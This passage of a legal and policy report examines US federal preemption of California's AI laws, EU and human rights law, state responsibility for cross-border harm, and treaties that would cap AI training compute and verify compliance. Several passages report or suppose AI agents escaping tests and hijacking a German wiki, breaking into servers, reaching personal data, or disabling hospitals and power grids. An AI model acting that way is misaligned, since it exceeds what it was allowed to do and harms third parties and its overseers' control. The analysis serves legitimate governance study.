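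| The state's suit against OpenAI | Little or nothing | The nuisance and unfair-competition claims |

It is unclear whether the draft would preempt the waiting period, because it defines "deploy" in two ways. Under the federal duties, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. The preemption section's definition doesn't mention a third party, so letting employees use a finished model might count as deployment. California could then defend the waiting period, and AB 1's rules on internal use, as rules about what happens after deployment. But a judge might well reply that the waiting period exists to slow the development of the next model. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words.

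The suit against OpenAI is much safer because it relies on laws that apply to every business, and the draft expressly preserves common-law remedies. OpenAI could argue that a court order on how it tests models would in effect regulate development, but the text gives that argument little support. The same protection should cover the nonprofit groups' suit to stop the leading companies from building new models, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). However, a claim that a company acted unlawfully by violating SB 53 would fail if that part of SB 53 were no longer in force.

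Lawyers disagree about how many other laws the clause would displace. In *US Federal*, DLA Piper expects laws on companion chatbots to survive. Bullock thinks the clause might displace some of them, if a company can comply only by changing how it trains its model. He also thinks it would almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, however, lists general laws on such material among those the draft preserves.

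### The argument over a single national standard

The sponsors want one set of rules for a product that companies sell in every state. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan's office says the draft would make the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws national, and that state attorneys general would help enforce them.

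Bullock makes a stronger argument for federal law. He argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government will have the staff, money and legal powers to regulate it. It can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so he thinks it should start now. He also doubts that New York's financial services department could regulate Californian software companies as rigorously as the US Department of Commerce.

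He still concludes that the draft, though the best federal framework proposed so far, is "net-negative as written". He worries less about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more dangerous and the political will to regulate them probably greater. AB 1 and SB 27, which arrived five months after he wrote this, are good evidence for his view.

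The federal protection offered in exchange is also uncertain. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The draft's duty to hire auditors would expire on the same day as the preemption clause, and developers would have a year to arrange the first audit, so there might be only about two years of audits. State attorneys general would have less independence than the phrase "joint enforcement" implies. If one of them sued over the audit rules and the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop and wait, even if the federal case were less aggressive.

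Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock would accept a narrower plan, in which Congress could displace state rules on frameworks, incident reports and audits only by replacing them with federal ones. That is a fair compromise. Companies would face one set of rules on each of those subjects, though they might still have to follow California's rules on others, such as a cap on research.

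The clause displaces no laws until Congress passes the draft or something like it, which may not happen. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expected the draft to fail because parts of industry and senior House Democrats opposed it.

### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. President Trump then tried to discourage those laws by executive order, without Congress. The Markup reported in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (11 December 2025) that the order exposed California most, because the state had enacted more AI regulations than any other.

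An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Executive Order 14365 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband grants. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws for the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order criticised only Colorado's law by name.

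That law would have required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", for example in hiring. The developer xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, and the federal government asked to join the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appeared to be the government's first attempt to void a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued that the law denied people equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended differences by race and sex while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

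The law never took effect in that form. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The legislature then replaced it with a weaker law, SB 26-189, which drops the compulsory bias audits and starts in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Legislators had been trying to revise the original before anyone sued, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the change. The federal argument also fits SB 53 poorly, because SB 53 does not concern discrimination.

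### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. That matters for SB 53, because most of its duties require companies to publish something.

Since a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements, states have been able to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome. For most other compelled speech, a state must show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen a narrow means, and few laws pass that test.

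A model's release date and languages are plainly factual, but a company's assessment of whether the model could help to kill 50 people is closer to an opinion. A court could block a law that requires such an assessment. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In a separate decision that year, it blocked a requirement that websites assess in writing the risk of exposing children to harmful content.

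California can answer that those laws made companies take positions on which speech is harmful, while SB 53, like a drug label, concerns physical dangers, in this case from threats such as weapons and cyberattacks. SB 53 also lets companies choose their own methods and thresholds. These differences are probably enough to save most of the act, but the parts that require a company to give its judgement about risk are more open to challenge than the parts that require facts.

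xAI has already tested the compelled-speech argument against another Californian law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) lists the case under the word "upheld", which overstates the result, because the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Laws aimed at what AI-made material says have done worse. In August 2025 another federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive AI-made election content.

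A duty to contain an agent or halt a training run does not compel speech, so AB 1's stop orders are easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge than a disclosure rule is. Developers may argue that software is expression, as some courts have accepted for published source code. That argument could help a company that wants to publish its model's weights, but it would do little for a company whose agents broke into someone else's servers.

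### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and judges have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even where Congress has not legislated. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local companies. None of California's AI measures favours local companies, so a challenger would have to rely on the measures' effects outside the state.

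*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the rule in effect governed how farmers in states such as Iowa built their barns. The producers argued that a state may not control business outside its borders in this way. The Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule and upheld the dismissal of their case.

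The decision left open another argument, based on a 1970 case under which a court can strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep some version of that test, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because the justices disagreed about whether judges can weigh that burden against a moral benefit such as kinder treatment of pigs.

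Safety is a more conventional benefit, but a state still needs evidence that its law provides it. In 1981 the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers after the state failed to show that they were more dangerous than the trucks it allowed. SB 53 costs developers little and should easily survive such a challenge. SB 27 could cost them billions of dollars in delayed research, and the state would need to explain why its cap reduces the danger.

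SB 27 also differs from the pork law because it covers developers according to their spending and training compute, whereas the pork law covered pork sold in California. *Ross* left in place an older objection to laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could hardly raise that objection, since they all have their headquarters in California. A developer based in Texas would have a stronger case, especially if it sold nothing in California. The legislature could reduce the risk by limiting the bill to companies that develop or sell models in the state. No court appears to have ruled on either constitutional objection to SB 53, and AB 1 and SB 27 are not yet law.

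### How far EU law reaches

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that trains a model in California and sells access to it in Germany must therefore meet the European duties on evaluation, security and incident reporting. Before selling the model, it must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documents and answers to the AI Office. The only exemption from appointing a representative is for some open-source models without systemic risk.

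A developer can avoid these duties by keeping its model out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer's licence clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider and the developer is not responsible. But the EU has about 450 million people, and few developers that spend billions on training will want to give up that market.

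The European Commission's power to enforce its rules against an American company comes mostly from the company's European customers. American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so the Commission would have to rely on the company's assets in Europe and its wish to keep selling there. The American government may also oppose enforcement. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

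The AI Act may also not cover a model that causes harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's experimental agents did when they hijacked a German wiki site. The site's owner might have to rely on ordinary European law, such as the rules against computer intrusion, and the German authorities would have to pursue a company whose staff and servers were mostly outside Europe.

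## What governments owe their own people and other states

The owner of the German wiki site that OpenAI's agents hijacked could take legal action against the company, but governments may also have failed in their duties. The United States left the testing largely unregulated, and German officials owe duties to people who live in Germany. Human rights law sets out what a state owes the people under its authority. A separate body of law, much of it from court rulings rather than treaties, covers what states owe one another.

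### The duty to protect life

The European Convention on Human Rights binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. Article 2 of the Convention, which protects the right to life, restricts killing by police and soldiers and obliges governments to protect people from dangers that others create.

The leading case on dangerous activities is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in November 2004. Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported that the tip had no protection against a methane explosion. The prime minister's environment office recommended repairs, but the city council resisted, and it later opposed a district mayor's attempt to close the tip temporarily. In April 1993 the methane exploded and the sliding refuse killed 39 people, nine of them from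 Öneryıldız's family, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. Two mayors received suspended fines worth about €9.70.

Turkey argued that if Article 2 covered such accidents, merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could amount to a violation. The court replied that the duty covers any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not", and that the nature of the risk helps determine whether a state has breached that duty. A state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. If officials know or ought to know of a real and immediate risk to particular people, they must take the necessary measures, unless these would impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The court found that Turkey had violated Article 2, because a gas-extraction system would have been affordable and Turkish regulations already required one.

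The government also blamed the residents for building their homes illegally. This argument failed because the authorities had tolerated the slum for years, taxed its residents and charged them for public services.

Twenty years later the European Court of Human Rights applied similar principles to a much more diffuse danger in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*. An association of older women and four individuals complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves worse. The court rejected the individuals' complaints because none had shown a pressing need for individual protection. It accepted the association's complaint under Article 8, which protects private and family life, and left open whether Article 2 applied.

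The European Court of Human Rights gave governments little freedom over whether to set adequate climate targets and much more over how to meet them. A government must put a timetable and interim targets into binding national rules, then act on them. The court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the right of access to a court, according to the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises compliance. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* explains that the committee asked for a further report in 2026 because Switzerland had still not done enough.

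### What a claim about a new technology would need

Suppose a regulator in a European country learns in March that a company's AI agents have twice escaped and disabled hospital computers. It could order the company to disconnect the agents but does nothing. In June the agents shut down an intensive-care unit and a patient dies.

The patient's family would first have to try the national courts, and would then have four months to apply to the European court. They would need to show that the regulator knew or ought to have known of the danger, and that it failed to take a reasonable step with a real prospect of preventing the death. They would not have to prove that the step would certainly have worked. Their claim would be strong, although Turkey's responsibility was clearer because the authorities themselves had set up the rubbish tip.

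A complaint that a government lets companies build AI that might one day kill everyone would be much weaker. An individual would struggle to show that the danger was immediate. An association could try the route that the Swiss women opened, but the judges in their case could rely on decades of climate science and on targets that governments had accepted in the Paris Agreement. There is no agreed way to measure the danger from AI and no agreed limit on it. The strongest complaint would be against a country with no rules at all, because the duty to regulate dangerous activities does not depend on an international target.

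The convention also offers little protection to people abroad. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over greenhouse gas emissions, because the six were outside those countries' jurisdiction. A patient in a German hospital would probably face the same obstacle in bringing a complaint against Britain over an agent developed in London. The United States is not a party to the convention.

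### Why American courts rarely order the government to act

The US Constitution mainly limits what officials may do to people and seldom requires them to protect anyone. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, but left the boy with him. When the boy was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had no constitutional duty to protect the boy from his father. The main exceptions are for people in official custody and, in many lower courts, for people whom officials have put in greater danger.

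*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) makes it hard to challenge a regulator in court for not enforcing the law. Prisoners on death row had asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for executions, a use it had never approved. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review such refusals, because an agency must decide how to use its limited staff. Congress can make these refusals reviewable by specifying in a statute when the agency must act.

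The wording of an AI bill can affect whether people can enforce it in court. The FRONTIER Act says the commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary chose not to, the people in danger would probably have no case. If the act said the secretary "shall" suspend the model within 24 hours of confirming the risk, their case would be much stronger, provided they could show that the danger affected them personally.

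Challengers have more success when an agency refuses to use a rulemaking power that Congress has given it. In 2007 the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. But the Clean Air Act had already given the agency that power, and Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI.

The American approach keeps judges from setting public budgets, which is a reasonable aim. The European court pursues the same aim by asking whether a precaution would have been a disproportionate burden. The European test is better for safety because a government that ignores a cheap precaution against a known danger at least has to explain itself to a judge.

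### How states became responsible for harm across borders

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. A private company owned the smelter, but the two governments agreed to arbitrate. The arbitrators ruled in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. They also limited the smelter's emissions. They had already awarded the United States $78,000, on top of $350,000 that Canada had agreed to pay for earlier damage.

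In 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, stated the broader rule that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that works for the UN, published articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. They never became a treaty, but several reflect customary law, which binds states because states generally follow it and accept it as law.

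Argentina tested these duties in the *Pulp Mills* case, after Uruguay authorised two mills on a river the countries share. The ICJ ruled in 2010 that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising them. But it found that Argentina had not proved that the mill in operation polluted the river unlawfully, so the mill stayed open. The court also said that states must assess the environmental effects of industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border.

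In July 2025 the International Court of Justice held, in a unanimous advisory opinion, that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. States are bound by the customary duties the opinion describes, although the opinion is not binding.

### What due diligence requires

A state owes due diligence, which means taking the measures reasonably expected of it to prevent harm from crossing its borders. It does not have to guarantee that it will succeed.

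A state can be at fault only if it knew of the danger or had good reason to. A government does not automatically know everything that happens in its country, but the ICJ lets an injured state rely on circumstantial evidence because most of the direct evidence is in the other state. This would help a victim of an AI agent whose logs belong to a foreign company. After the disclosures of summer 2026, the American government could hardly claim that escapes were unforeseeable. International law also treats California's officials as part of the American state, so the federal government could not easily deny knowing about a warning sent to them.

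A state that knows of a serious risk should have it assessed before the activity starts. It must also pass suitable rules and make companies follow them, and it cannot use its own constitution as an excuse for failing to do so. If Congress displaced California's AI rules without replacing them, the United States would still have to answer to other countries for the gap.

A state must also warn other states of danger. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state must report an emergency without delay. It should also notify its neighbours before authorising a hazardous project and wait up to six months for their reply. Few governments would accept that wait for an AI training run, though it is reasonable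 for a project such as a pulp mill.

States must take more care as the danger grows and as scientists learn more about it. Rules that were adequate for chatbots may be too weak for agents that can break into a power grid. A rich state with several frontier developers must also do more than a poor one that hosts a single data centre.

Under a due diligence standard, a state that took proper care has breached no duty, even if its activities harm another state. A 1972 treaty sets a stricter rule for space objects, making the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and settled for C$3 million. No treaty imposes similar liability for AI or for engineered organisms in general.

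### A worked case

A private company in state A tests an experimental agent. The agent escapes and shuts down part of state B's power grid for two days, causing twelve deaths and $800 million in damage. State A's responsibility depends on what its own officials did, because a state is not normally responsible for the acts of private companies.

| What happened in state A | Whose conduct is it? | Is A responsible? |
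|---|---|---|
| The company's engineers left the test unmonitored | The company's | Not for this alone |
| A's intelligence service told the company to aim the agent at B's grid | A's, because the company acted on its instructions | Yes, for the attack itself |
| A's regulator received two reports of earlier escapes and ignored them | A's | Probably, for failing to prevent the harm |
| A had no rules on such tests, although the danger was well known | A's | Arguably, for failing to regulate |
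| A learned of the attack on the first evening and told B three days later | A's | Probably, for failing to warn |
| A publicly endorsed the attack and ordered the company to continue | A's, because it adopted the conduct as its own | Yes |

A licence or an ordinary government contract would not be enough to attribute the company's acts to State A. State B would have to show that State A instructed the company to carry out the operation that caused the harm, or had effective control over it.

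The same analysis applies if the company's engineered virus escapes through a laboratory drain and destroys B's crops. B's case would probably be easier, because crop damage is physical and there are recognised standards for biological containment. If A had licensed the laboratory without checking its drains, B could compare that omission with what careful regulators do.

### What state B could do

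B would normally begin by demanding that A stop the tests, share what it knows and pay compensation. Many disputes end in a negotiated payment, but some states never make a claim. No government brought a case against the Soviet Union, for example, after Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe.

State B could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) only if both states had consented, whether by a general declaration, a treaty or an agreement about this dispute. Fewer than half of the world's states have made a general declaration. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s and China has none, so neither of the two leading AI powers would be easy to sue there.

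A state that wins its case might still receive no compensation. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but awarded Bosnia no compensation because it could not be sure that the killing would have been stopped if Serbia had tried to prevent it. Similarly, if A had ignored two reports, B would have to show that acting on them would have prevented the blackout in order to be compensated.

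B could also take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another comply. B might bar A's airlines from landing, despite an agreement that lets them, until A regulates the tests. B must first ask A to comply and offer to negotiate, unless it urgently needs to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force, so B could not bomb the data centre. If B is mistaken about A's breach, the countermeasures are unlawful. A small state would also have to consider how a more powerful one might retaliate.

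Waiting for A to comply would help little while the agent was still attacking. B might then disable the company's servers remotely and plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The plea is hard to establish, and it fails if the act seriously harms another state's essential interests.

### The dispute over purely digital harm

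The International Law Commission's prevention articles cover harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". A blackout that kills patients arguably qualifies, even if it begins with software. Copying personnel records probably does not, so the articles may not help a state whose data an agent steals.

Governments disagree about whether a more general duty applies online. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory to commit wrongful acts by computer, but described this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands consider due diligence binding in cyberspace. Israel in 2020 and the United Kingdom in 2021 said that state practice had not yet established such a rule.

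The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre, takes a middle position. It recognises a duty to stop serious cyber harm that a state knows or should know about, but not a general duty to prevent future harm. Under this view, A would have to help end the attack on B's grid but need not have regulated the test in advance. AI agents can finish an attack before any official hears of it, so a duty only to stop attacks may take effect too late.

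The law professors Antonio Coco and Talita Dias argued in a 2021 paper that the dispute over a special cyber rule matters less than it seems, because older duties, including those in human rights law, apply online unless states have agreed otherwise. Their argument is persuasive for an attack that kills people and damages equipment, since it would be odd for a state's duty to depend on whether the harm began in software or in physical equipment. It is less persuasive for lost data or income, because governments have had years to accept a binding rule on such harm and several have declined.

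Scholarship on state responsibility for AI has focused on weapons. In a 2023 paper on military AI, Bérénice Boutin argues that a state can be responsible for failures during development and purchase as well as for unlawful use. Her reasoning is also useful for civilian AI agents that cause harm during a test, though the state usually regulates those agents rather than developing them.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

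The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It has not entered into force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but no other ratification. Even if the other four ratifications had arrived on 10 December, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

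The convention requires governments to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies for victims. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But the Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that the convention is not meant to create new human rights obligations. It mainly adds procedures, such as risk assessment and independent oversight, for meeting obligations states already have.

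The rules in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway chose to apply the rules, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the resulting uncertainty, given how much AI private companies develop. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* finds from the negotiating documents that governments weakened the protections during the talks.

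The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. However, a system with both security and civilian uses remains covered for its civilian uses, and security work must still comply with other international law. Opinio Juris's description of the security exemption as "blanket" is therefore slightly too strong.

The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet made available, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's escaped agents reached Australian employees' names and addresses, so the treaty would probably cover similar testing. It is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, which has an exclusion for research models that OpenAI can invoke.

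Governments will have to report on their progress within two years of joining, and to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty creates no court and no fines. A victim in a member country would still have to go to national courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights, under the older convention.

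## Treaties that could bind states and check compliance

Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable care, but it sets no numerical limits and gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a laboratory or data centre. States can create such limits and inspection rights by treaty. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so each of them has to bind companies through its own law.

When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it promised other states that nobody in the country would make chemical weapons. Congress wrote that promise into a statute in 1998, and the Commerce Department issued regulations. A factory that makes more than a set amount of certain chemicals must now report its production and admit international inspectors. The government can penalise an owner who refuses. If it doesn't enforce the law, it breaks its promise to the other members, and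 they can act against the United States.

### Four treaties compared

| Treaty | What states count | Who inspects | What can follow a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force since 1970) | Nuclear material | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Weapons stocks, production plants and listed chemicals | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Loss of treaty rights, sanctions, referral to the UN |
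| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Nothing | Nobody | A complaint to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1989) | Production and trade of ozone-damaging chemicals | Nobody; states report their own figures | Assistance, warnings, loss of treaty rights |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The others promise not to acquire any, declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check that none has gone missing. The agency uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors compare what entered a plant with what left and what remains, and rely on cameras and seals between visits. Counting alone isn't enough at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures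 it to within 1%, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error.

Undeclared material is a bigger problem. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states may decline to sign it. The agency also can't punish violations. Its board reports them to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The board reported North Korea in 1993. North Korea left the treaty ten years later, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite sanctions. Other governments had years of warning from safeguards but failed to stop the weapons programme.

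Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has ever used this power. A government that demands an inspection risks having to reveal its intelligence sources, being embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and facing a demand in return. Syria joined in 2013, concealed part of its arsenal and used sarin again in 2017. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021.

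The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The talks failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The concern about catching cheats was reasonable, because a tank that grows vaccine can also grow a weapon. A few cells can also become a large stock within days, so biology has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb.

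Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are trying again, through a working group that must send recommendations on seven subjects, including verification, to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group's August session made progress on a body to review new science, but that states remained divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. The group had five days of negotiation left when it met again on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

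The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four, although it also has no inspectors. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer members got more time to comply, and money from a common fund. Every UN member state has joined. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and emissions fell. No government controlled this check, but training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air.

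### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of a possible AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks until someone knows how to make it safe.

The draft would ban training with more than 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 starts to treat a model as a frontier model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

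The limits apply to computation because software is much harder to monitor than hardware, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains. Members would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would monitor the sites continuously, and any chips whose activity they couldn't establish would have to be off. Members would also track new chips from the factory and generally refuse to sell any to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade.

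An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. A country would have to open a site to a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so either member could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the convention's executive council votes to stop it, yet no country has ever requested one.

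If a member broke the rules, the council could demand more monitoring, take away its chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, against any country trying to build superintelligence. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

This is legally the weakest part of the draft. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. States that sign a treaty also can't give up the rights of a country that hasn't signed it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its authors are not "well-versed in international law".

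Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They add that written conditions would deter violations and limit abuse. That might be true for small countries. But China and the United States are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. Each would instead be deterred by the prospect of the other starting training again too.

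### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Four of the proposals specify limits on training: the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Inspectors on site? | Measures to find hidden sites? |
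|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Yes | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No | No |

The strictest proposed limit on training AI models is a thousandth of the loosest, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Two of the four treaty proposals include no way to find chips that a government fails to declare. Iraq violated its nuclear treaty obligations in a similar way, by carrying out nuclear work it hadn't declared.

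Proposals also differ in how long a delay should last. The MIRI draft has no end date. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A fixed date would be easier for reluctant governments to accept, but it could arrive before anyone had solved the safety problems.

### What inspectors can check today

Checking compliance with a limit on computation requires tracking new chips, watching declared chips and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is the easiest of the three. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. China is building its own supply chain, so tracking may become harder.

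Inspectors can already monitor declared chips crudely, by cutting the power and confirming that it stays off. It is much harder to prove that a data centre serving customers is not also being used to train a forbidden model, especially without revealing the owner's secrets. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 tools and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Two more recent papers describe methods that are still in research. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into a chip, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

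| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Electricity meters | That a large cluster is running, but not what it computes | Usable now for rough checks |
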